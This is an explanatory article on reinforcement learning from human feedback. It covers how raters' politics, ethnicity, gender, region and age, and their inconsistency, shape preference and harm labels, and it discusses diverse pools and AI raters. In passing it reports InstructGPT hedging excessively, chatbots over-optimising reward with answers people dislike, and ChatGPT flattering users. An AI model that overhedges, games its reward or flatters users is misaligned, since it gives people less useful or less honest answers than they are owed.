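# How raters' backgrounds bias AI systems trained on human feedback, and whether diverse pools, blinding and rubrics help

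## How human ratings train an AI system, and who gives them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In pretraining, such a model first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining gives the model fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but does not favour helpful answers over rude or invented ones. So the developer pays people to compare the model's answers, then trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. Companies and researchers call these people annotators, labellers, contractors or raters.

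Raters disagree partly because of carelessness and individual taste, but some of their disagreement is correlated with their politics, gender, ethnicity, country, age or expertise. A few dozen or a few thousand raters may shape a product that hundreds of millions of people use. It therefore matters whether their backgrounds affect the product, and whether a developer can change that effect by recruiting other raters, hiding information from them or giving them stricter criteria.

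### From a comparison to a chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user types in). Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs, each a record of which of two answers the rater preferred, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Contractors could mark two answers as tied, but the researchers dropped the ties.

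Other developers show raters two answers at a time and ask how much better one is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes early work at the AI company Anthropic that used an eight-point scale. The developers still reduced each rating to a simple choice between the two answers before training, so a faint preference counted as much as a strong one. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

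The preference pairs train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and produces one number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater would choose A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. During training, the penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small.

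The formula has no term for who the rater is. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, a score gap of 1 fits the data equally well whether the other 27 misread the question or belong to a group that firmly holds the opposite view.

The last step involves no people. The chatbot answers a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had trained on written examples, because a chatbot can over-optimise, reaching high scores with answers that people would not like. After this training, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many.

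Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It adjusts the chatbot directly, making the answer the rater chose more probable and the rejected answer less probable, relative to a fixed copy of the starting model.

Raters are only one influence on the result. Ouyang and colleagues also named the researchers who wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions, the customers whose prompts made up most of the comparison data, and the underlying model with its pretraining text. These influences are hard to separate, because in the ratings alone an effect of the instructions can look like the raters' own preference. InstructGPT, for example, hedged too much, sometimes offering several possible answers to a question that had one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened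 because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. Contractors may then have favoured answers that hedged, which the reward model learned to score highly.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It flatters them, since two people who ticked boxes at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

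kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 answers as harmful or fine, and each finds 30 harmful. They agree that 20 are harmful and that 60 are fine, so observed agreement is 0.80. If each had given 30 "harmful" verdicts at random, they would be expected to agree on "harmful" for 9% of the answers (0.3 × 0.3) and on "fine" for 49% (0.7 × 0.7), for a total of 0.58. Kappa divides the agreement above chance (0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22) by the maximum possible above chance (1 − 0.58 = 0.42), which gives 0.52, or about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

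Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the same example, observed disagreement is 0.20 and chance disagreement, calculated by pooling all 200 verdicts, is about 0.42, so alpha is 0.53. The two statistics barely differ here. Alpha is more useful in larger datasets, because it allows any number of raters and can be calculated even when some raters skipped some items. On a numerical scale, it can also treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

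Neither number shows why raters disagree, because carelessness, personal taste and a clash between two groups all lower both. A high value can mean that the raters found the right answer, that they resemble one another, or that the developer dismissed the raters who disagreed.

### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It screened candidates on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement, and on how well they answered delicate prompts. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

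Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Half were men and 44% women. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American; by ethnicity, 53% described themselves as Southeast Asian, 32% as White and 11% as Black. With so few respondents, each person changes a percentage by about five points. Still, the group differed clearly from the one OpenAI had used about two years earlier for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where the 21 raters who answered a similar survey were more likely to be White and American.

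The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If two contractors would agree half the time by chance, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other at a similar rate, about 73%, on the earlier summarising task. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%.

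Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether reward models learn preferences peculiar to the raters who trained them. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the unseen group and 72.4% for the raters in the training set. This small drop is decent evidence that the models had learned more than the quirks of particular raters. It is weak evidence about anyone outside the pool, because all five groups were hired through the same process and the researchers themselves called the pool clearly unrepresentative of the people the model would affect. To save money, they also had only one contractor label most comparisons, so disagreement between raters cannot be measured in most of the data.

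In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, the journalist Cox (2026) described an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Internal documents show that the contractors are training it to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. The Project Lily contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal details. These raters have to guess what a stranger wanted, and their own backgrounds can influence the guess.

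According to an internal document that Cox (2026) reported on in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, OpenAI's projects have more than ten thousand contractors in some cases. Some of these contractors had used a chatbot to do the work.

Outsiders have only partial information about who makes up this workforce. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers, conducted between April and July 2025 by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a nonprofit. Of those who gave their gender or ethnicity, 52% were women, 39% men and 80% White; 34% of respondents reported a disability. Respondents worked for 28 vendors at a median of $15 an hour. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so these percentages may differ considerably from those for US raters as a whole. The sample also includes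 search quality raters and content writers, so not all respondents rate chatbot answers. Most respondents (87%) said they regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, which bears on the quality of ratings whatever the rater's background.

Other raters earn far more. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with contractors, including some who work on ChatGPT, advertises an average of $86 an hour. It told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters now offer attorneys up to that rate. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a better-paid workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees who cannot find other work. Findings about the preferences of generalists paid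 $15 an hour may not apply to these better-paid raters.

Developers could settle much of this by publishing who their raters are, but they publish very little. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public alignment reports and system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release) from 2017 onwards. They concluded that the company discloses too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge how well its deployed systems reflect a plurality of views. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Developers also use AI systems as raters, and outsiders do not know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people.

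### What "bias" can mean here

Suppose a chatbot's answer includes a joke about religious fasting. Most raters from one country find it offensive, most raters from another do not, and the difference is too consistent to be noise. Whether this difference is a bias depends on what the ratings are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three possible purposes, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

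On the extension view, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. The right rating is the one the designers would have given. If the designers would have allowed a joke that some raters object to, those raters are mistaken, and the developer may correct them, overrule them or drop them from the pool. An unrepresentative pool is not a defect on this view, and Coyne expects the pool to lean towards people who resemble the designers.

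Raters can instead supply evidence about something the designers do not know. When the question is factual, such as whether a medicine's dosage is correct, two groups that give opposite answers cannot both be right, and the developer should look for expertise. When the question is whether an answer could cause harm, the people it might hurt may notice a danger that others miss, so a varied pool finds more harms even if its proportions match no population. When the question is what a community thinks, the raters work like the sample in an opinion poll, and the pool is biased if its proportions differ from the community's. If 70% of the community would find the joke offensive, a majority vote that labels it simply "offensive" discards the information that 30% would not.

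Under the authority view, ratings count because of who gives them, as votes do. Coyne compares the raters to a small legislature. The developer then has a reason to follow their decision even when it believes they are mistaken, and discarding a group's ratings is like discarding its ballots. Taking a rating job is not enough to give someone this authority. Coyne requires a random or representative pool and, probably, a developer that has agreed to be bound by it. InstructGPT's contractors, whom OpenAI had screened for agreement with its researchers, did not have this authority.

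The meaning of agreement statistics also depends on the raters' role. High agreement, as measured by kappa, is a good sign if raters are applying the designers' standard or reporting facts. If they represent a divided public, there is no reason to expect high agreement, and a developer that removes outliers to raise it discards the information it paid to collect.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF as evidence, because Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. Neither project fit its category consistently. Anthropic kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which let its own views influence the ratings. OpenAI told its contractors to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not make clear whose idea of harm to apply. Raters could reasonably have used company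 policy, community standards or their own conscience. Coyne suggests that such vagueness partly explains why agreement between raters is often low in this field. If he is right, some apparent conflicts of values between raters are differences in how they interpreted the task.

Coyne advises picking the view to suit the question. Designers may decide a chatbot's tone, knowledgeable raters should check its facts, and a sample of the community should judge what is offensive. He would give representative raters real authority over political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Many readers will object to this last example because the winner is a matter of fact, yet by Coyne's reasoning a pool that split along party lines over whether to state it would be working as intended.

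## How raters' backgrounds affect judgments of harm and offence

Researchers measure the effect of background by having people from different groups rate the same items. Much of the early work was on toxic language, such as insults and hate speech, because websites train automatic filters on people's ratings of it. Later studies covered chatbot conversations and AI-generated images.

### Politics, racist beliefs and race

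In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two online studies in the United States. In the first, 641 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, rated the same 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were racist towards Black people, including one that asked why there was no white history month. Five contained swear words that targeted nobody. The other five were in African American English (AAE), a set of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them, and contained neither swearing nor racism. The participants, who were 85% white and 13% Black, then answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

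Offensiveness ratings of the racist posts varied far more with raters' attitudes than with their race. Raters who scored higher on a questionnaire about racist beliefs tended to find the posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). More conservative raters also tended to find them less offensive, with a correlation of −0.37. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59, a gap 0.30 times the typical spread of scores within a group (Cohen's d). The gap between women and men was about as large, at 0.32.

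Judging by squared correlations, racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variance (the overall spread in scores) in how offensive raters found the racist posts, and politics accounts for 14%. A rough conversion from d gives 2 or 3% for gender and 1% for race, the latter partly because so few participants were Black. The figure for racist beliefs is somewhat circular, because people who agree with a post are unlikely to call it offensive. The questionnaire measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts played down anti-Black racism.

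Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between white and Black raters' offensiveness scores for the AAE posts (d = 0.14), though they had expected white raters to give higher scores. With only about 80 Black participants, the study could rule out a large gap but not a small one. Conservative politics and racist beliefs did predict ratings of these posts, but weakly. In the first study, both had correlations below 0.1 with calling the posts racist, and the correlation for politics fell just short of statistical significance. Neither predicted offensiveness ratings in that study.

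The second study was closer to ordinary data collection, with 571 posts, 173 raters and six ratings per post. Conservatives now rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the link between raters' racist beliefs and their offensiveness ratings narrowly missed statistical significance. But some of the apparent reaction to the dialect may be a reaction to particular words, because these posts could also contain swearing or a reclaimed slur. Conservatives rated posts with the slur as much more racist, and in the first study conservative and traditionally minded raters had also objected more to plain swearing.

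Sap and colleagues also compared their raters with Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On racist posts, its scores correlated slightly better with the judgments of raters who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of raters who scored low (0.17). The difference was not quite statistically significant, and they called the comparison a pilot.

### Chatbot conversations, images and 21 countries

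*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents judgments of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A group of 173 raters in the US and India each judged part of a set of 990 conversations. Another 123 US raters, recruited for a balance of age and ethnicity, each judged all of the other 350. Raters answered 16 or 24 questions per conversation about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. The dataset's total of over 2.5 million ratings counts every answer to every question, but the answers come from just under 300 people, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn about groups.

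DICES has at least 60 ratings per item, enough to compare groups on a single conversation, while most datasets have three to five. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 white raters. Women and men differed much less (61% and 55%). Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the racial gap, which is plausible. But they picked the example to illustrate a point, and among hundreds of conversations, a few gaps of this size would turn up by chance.

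Their analysis of the whole dataset, with 252 raters left after quality checks, found that the effect of gender depended on ethnicity and was particularly strong among South Asian and East Asian women. More severe content affected ratings in every ethnic group, especially among Indigenous and South Asian raters. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so the findings about them may reflect a few individuals.

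In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues applied the approach to AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 images and the prompts that produced them. The 637 raters were spread about evenly across 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, such as Black women aged 18 to 27. Each rater judged how harmful they found about 50 images and how harmful they thought others would find them.

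In a random pair of ratings, one from a woman and one from a man, the woman's was higher with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The equivalent probability was 0.57 for Black and white raters, the largest ethnic gap, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age bands. Even the age difference was statistically significant, as very small differences can be in a dataset with some 32,000 responses. When raters estimated how others would react, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity, so the difference between groups depends partly on which question the developer asks.

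Small differences between groups' ratings can still change a label. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary safety evaluation by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each set. Of the 450 images in the bias category, Black, Latino and South Asian raters, as groups, each flagged between 24 and 28 that the raters outside their group passed.

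Trained experts also differ from the crowd, though in no consistent direction. Google's safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 DICES conversations, nearly always because the experts saw a danger and the crowd did not. In DIVE, by contrast, raters trained in safety policy had rated many images safe that the new raters found harmful, especially stereotyped or hateful ones. Rastogi and colleagues see this as a sign of blind spots in standard evaluations. But the way they chose images guaranteed much of this result, because they gave first priority to images that two of five policy raters had called unsafe and the majority had called safe.

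For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate 4,554 English-language comments for offensiveness. Each comment received at least three ratings from every region. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within a region, and from 0.09 to 0.11 between a region and the rest. North Americans agreed with each other about 30% more than with outsiders, but the absolute difference was small (0.14 versus 0.11). Two raters from the same region disagreed nearly as much as two from different regions. Agreement was low partly because the researchers deliberately chose half of the comments for having divided earlier raters.

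Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, a sexual orientation or transgender people. One comment asked whether growing public support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American samples found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, East Asia, Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa did not.

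Language complicates such comparisons. Everyone in D3CODE reported good English, but raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Americans and Australians are unlikely to understand English comments less well, so raters elsewhere may have guessed instead of admitting confusion. If so, some of the apparent cultural disagreement is due to difficulty with language.

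### Separating the group from the rater and the item

A comparison of group averages can mislead, because one harsh rater may supply dozens of ratings and one group may happen to receive nastier comments. Researchers deal with this by using a mixed-effects (or multilevel) model, which splits each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + group effect + rater effect + item effect + remainder

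The group effect is how far a group's average rating is above or below the overall average. The rater effect is how much harsher or milder one person is than the rest of their group, and the item effect is how offensive people in general find a comment. The model treats the raters and items as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each varies.

Suppose four people, two from group A and two from group B, rate two comments from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive).

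| Rater | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| B2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The eight ratings average 3, and their squared distances from that average add up to 16. The comments average 2 and 4, each one point from 3, which accounts for 8 of the 16 (1 squared, times eight ratings). The groups average 2.5 and 3.5, each half a point from 3, which accounts for 2. Each rater's average is half a point from their group's average, which accounts for another 2. Differences between comments therefore explain 50% of the variance, differences between groups 12.5%, and differences between raters within a group 12.5%. The remaining 4, or 25%, is unexplained. A mixed-effects model would adjust these shares to allow for chance in which raters and comments the researchers sampled.

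Group B is one point harsher than group A. But the two people in each group also differ by one point, so the gap could easily come from which people the researchers happened to recruit. The researchers would need more raters to settle this, even if the same four people rated another thousand comments.

The average gap also describes neither comment, because the groups agree on comment 1, where both average 2, and differ by two points on comment 2. A model can account for this by including an interaction between group and item, which here would explain half of the remainder. The lynching conversation may be an example of such an interaction.

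Leaving differences between individual raters out of a statistical model makes group effects look more certain than they are. Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced the POPQUORN dataset in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* A sample of 262 people, matched to the US population by sex, age and race, rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments on a five-point scale. Each person rated about 50 comments. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored the same comment 0.18 points higher on average, white raters 0.10 lower and Hispanic raters 0.41 lower. People aged 60 to 64 scored comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Scores did not differ significantly between men and women or between people with different levels of education.

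Pei and Jurgens's model included a term for the comment but not for the rater, so it treated 50 ratings from one person as independent. If a tenth of the variance left after accounting for the comment lies between raters, the true margins of error are about 2.4 times as wide as the model's. The gap between Black and Asian raters would then no longer be statistically significant. The larger gaps, for Hispanic raters and for people in their early sixties, would still be significant, but only narrowly.

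### How much background explains

If ratings follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, DIVE's probability of 0.57 for Black and white raters means ethnicity explains about 1.5% of the variance in the two groups' ratings. Gender explains less than 1%. In a 2024 study by Hu and Collier, persona variables (facts about a rater, such as demographics) accounted for less than 10% of the variance in ratings (cited in Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*).

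A tougher test is whether a rater's background helps predict that person's ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets, including the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings and the US raters' judgments of the DICES conversations, totalling 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They then trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each rating. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both.

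When the model was trained on other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions somewhat. Each rater's identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number gained almost nothing. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, demographics barely helped. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the improvement from demographics mainly to raters with a unique combination of characteristics. Their demographics identified them individually, so the model could learn one person's habits rather than a group's.

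Biester and colleagues (2022), cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, found no relevant association between raters' gender and their ratings. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Salminen and colleagues had people from 50 countries score the same comments. Nationality had a significant effect, but Salminen and colleagues wrote in the title of their 2018 paper that interpretations of online hate vary "by country, but more by individual".

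These results conflict less than they seem to, because the gap between group averages can be significant even when group membership predicts individual ratings very poorly. In the example above, knowing that a rater belongs to group B raises the best guess of their rating by half a point, but individual ratings differ from the average by up to two points.

Orlikowski and colleagues note that raters' backgrounds seem to matter most when the content concerns their own identity, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. Mixing such comments with ordinary rudeness in a dataset dilutes the effect. This may be why Sap and colleagues found a gender gap on overtly racist posts, while Pei and Jurgens found none across a mixture of Reddit comments.

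Small samples can produce false gaps and hide real ones. Orlikowski and colleagues' safety data came from only 104 people, so very few shared any given combination of age, gender, race and education, and the model could have missed a modest pattern. Some recorded backgrounds are also wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that people outside the United States sometimes claim to be American to get better-paid work, which makes comparisons between countries less reliable.

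Census categories are a crude substitute for what people believe. Orlikowski and colleagues had no data on politics or attitudes, which were the strongest predictors in Sap and colleagues' study. Davani and colleagues tried grouping raters by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values instead of by region. Members of one of the six resulting groups, who gave low scores to every moral value, agreed with each other 46% more than with outsiders, a larger difference than for any region. Members of another group agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Values may be a better guide than geography for some raters, but shared values do not guarantee similar ratings.

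Raters' backgrounds can bias results even when they explain only a small share of the variance, because averaging many ratings cancels out individual quirks and carelessness but not a tendency that everyone in the pool shares. If all the raters came from group B, comment 2 would average about 5 however many of them the developer hired. The low figures for variance explained describe single ratings from mixed pools, so they understate the effect of recruiting from only one group.

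### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some of the variance that background doesn't explain comes from people who answer the same question inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings do not express a settled preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many make up their minds on the spot, using whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were.

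One PRISM participant scored the same friendly chatbot reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A PluriHarms participant gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Such extremes were unusual. When the same person scored two PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. These percentages come from only three pairs of prompts.

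The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers probably could not use them to screen out such raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the problem persisted among raters who had passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness was not the only cause.

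Flipping a label does not necessarily correct it. There is no independent standard for how harmful these prompts are, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model. The link between consistency and severity may also be partly arithmetical. A rater who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to give two similar prompts very different scores, and so looks consistent. If many raters are like that, the filtering favours severe raters over more discriminating ones. It is safer to conclude that unstable ratings are common enough to change many labels, and that developers cannot detect them if each person rates each item only once.

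Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose one reason a person's ratings might drift. Someone who has spent weeks reading distressing material may begin to prefer different answers, for example more emotionally validating ones. If such changes were random and independent, they would average out over many ratings. But if many raters worked under the same stressful conditions and changed in the same direction, the reward model would learn the shift as though it were a preference about quality. This bias would come from working conditions and could affect raters of any background.

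Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer definitions, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data, so the idea remains a hypothesis. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and much less from people who compare chatbot answers. Testing the idea properly would require records of what each rater had seen and for how long, which public datasets usually lack.

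### AI systems in place of raters

When developers use AI systems as raters, it matters whose judgments the systems resemble. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four small open models label comments from four datasets, including those of Sap and Davani, and counted "ghost predictions", labels that no human rater had given to the same comment. The larger models were more confident in these predictions than the smaller ones. All four models diverged systematically from raters in sub-Saharan Africa. Lai and colleagues suspect the models' pretraining text is the cause, but they did not test this. Their method reduces each rater to three numbers summarising how badly the model's predictions fit that person's labels, so it cannot identify which comments caused the mismatch.

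Brown and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They had three larger models label four datasets of comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, then calculated how often each model agreed with raters of different genders, races and education levels. The probability of agreement stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. The group with higher agreement also varied by dataset: the models agreed slightly more often with white raters on POPQUORN and with non-white raters on another dataset. Disagreement among the human raters predicted the models' agreement with them far better than any demographic characteristic did.

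All the models in both studies date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The two findings can both be true. Lai and colleagues found the mismatch when comparing world regions, which Brown and colleagues did not do. Brown and colleagues also sorted raters into only two racial categories, white and non-white. In POPQUORN, Black raters gave higher offensiveness scores than white raters and Hispanic raters gave lower ones, so combining non-white groups can hide both differences.

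## How raters' backgrounds affect which chatbot answers they prefer

Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is a broader task than judging whether a comment is offensive. A rater may prefer an answer because it is accurate, friendly or brief, or because it fits their politics, and a preference pair does not record the reason. To find out whether background affects these choices, researchers need data that link each rating to facts about the rater.

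### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most detailed collections of data on how raters' backgrounds relate to the chatbot answers they prefer. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, which finds participants for online studies. Two groups of about 300 roughly matched the British and American populations by age, ethnicity and gender. The researchers spread the rest of the sample across other regions.

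Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, and an ID links each score to the participant's survey.

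Participants in the survey largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important in a chatbot's answers. The average importance scores for these qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100, and most people's scores were close to the average. Participants disagreed more about how important it was for a chatbot to reflect their own values. The average score for this was 54, and the scores were widely spread.

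Background also affected what people talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion predicted who raised each one. They found that 11% of the associations they tested were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues, and people from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did.

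This complicates any comparison of groups' scores. In Kirk and colleagues' example, if men ask about aliens more often and a model answers those questions poorly, men will give it lower scores even if they like the same kinds of answers as women. But topics do not explain all the disagreement, because people still preferred different answers within clusters of nearly identical questions. In one such cluster, fourteen participants, seven religious and seven not, asked some version of "Does God exist?"

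Model rankings varied with the raters' region. Compared with the ranking from all participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings, and PRISM's groups for Africa and Asia contain at most a few hundred people each.

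The researchers also used a simulation to test how much it matters who picks the model. They repeatedly drew a small group from the US sample, let it choose the model its members had rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model would suit everyone else. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the population liked less. Compared with 100 people drawn from the whole sample, 100 men tended to choose a worse model for the US population. A group of 100 white participants tended to choose a slightly better model for the population as a whole, but a worse one for people who were not white.

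The most popular model in the US sample was the top choice of 45% of the participants who saw it beside other models' answers. That is well above the 25% or so that an average model would get with four answers on the screen, but most participants still preferred another answer. This disagreement doesn't show that preferences differ between groups, because several models may have been almost equally good and some raters are inconsistent.

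### Age, country and politics in larger samples

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ran a much larger study, HUMAINE, at Prolific and reported it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the UK and US to fill 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities.

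The Bradley-Terry formula that most reward models use has no term for the rater. Petrova and colleagues used a version that has one, and that also allows for ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here ν sets how common ties are, and η is model A's advantage over model B for a particular rater. That advantage is the difference in the models' overall strength plus adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. Suppose the models are equally strong overall and ν is 0.2. A rater whose adjustments are zero has a 45% chance of choosing each model and a 9% chance of calling a tie. If the adjustments instead add 0.1 to η, the chance of choosing A rises to 50% and the chance of choosing B falls to 41%.

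Of the characteristics analysed, age divided people most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among Americans, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first with people aged 18 to 34 and fifth with those over 55. Among Britons, it came second and tenth with the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did best among older people. The analysis left out gender and education, so it cannot show whether age matters more than either of them. Differences in rank can also exaggerate differences in opinion, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a slight change in votes could reorder them.

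In June 2026 Prolific published an update, *The State of HUMAINE*, covering 51 AI models and 23,707 people. Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of the differences in how people judge, such as whether one quality decides their vote or all of them point the same way. This figure does not directly measure which answer people choose. Prolific's best statistical models predicted the winner of a comparison about 66% of the time, and adding information about the rater barely improved their predictions.

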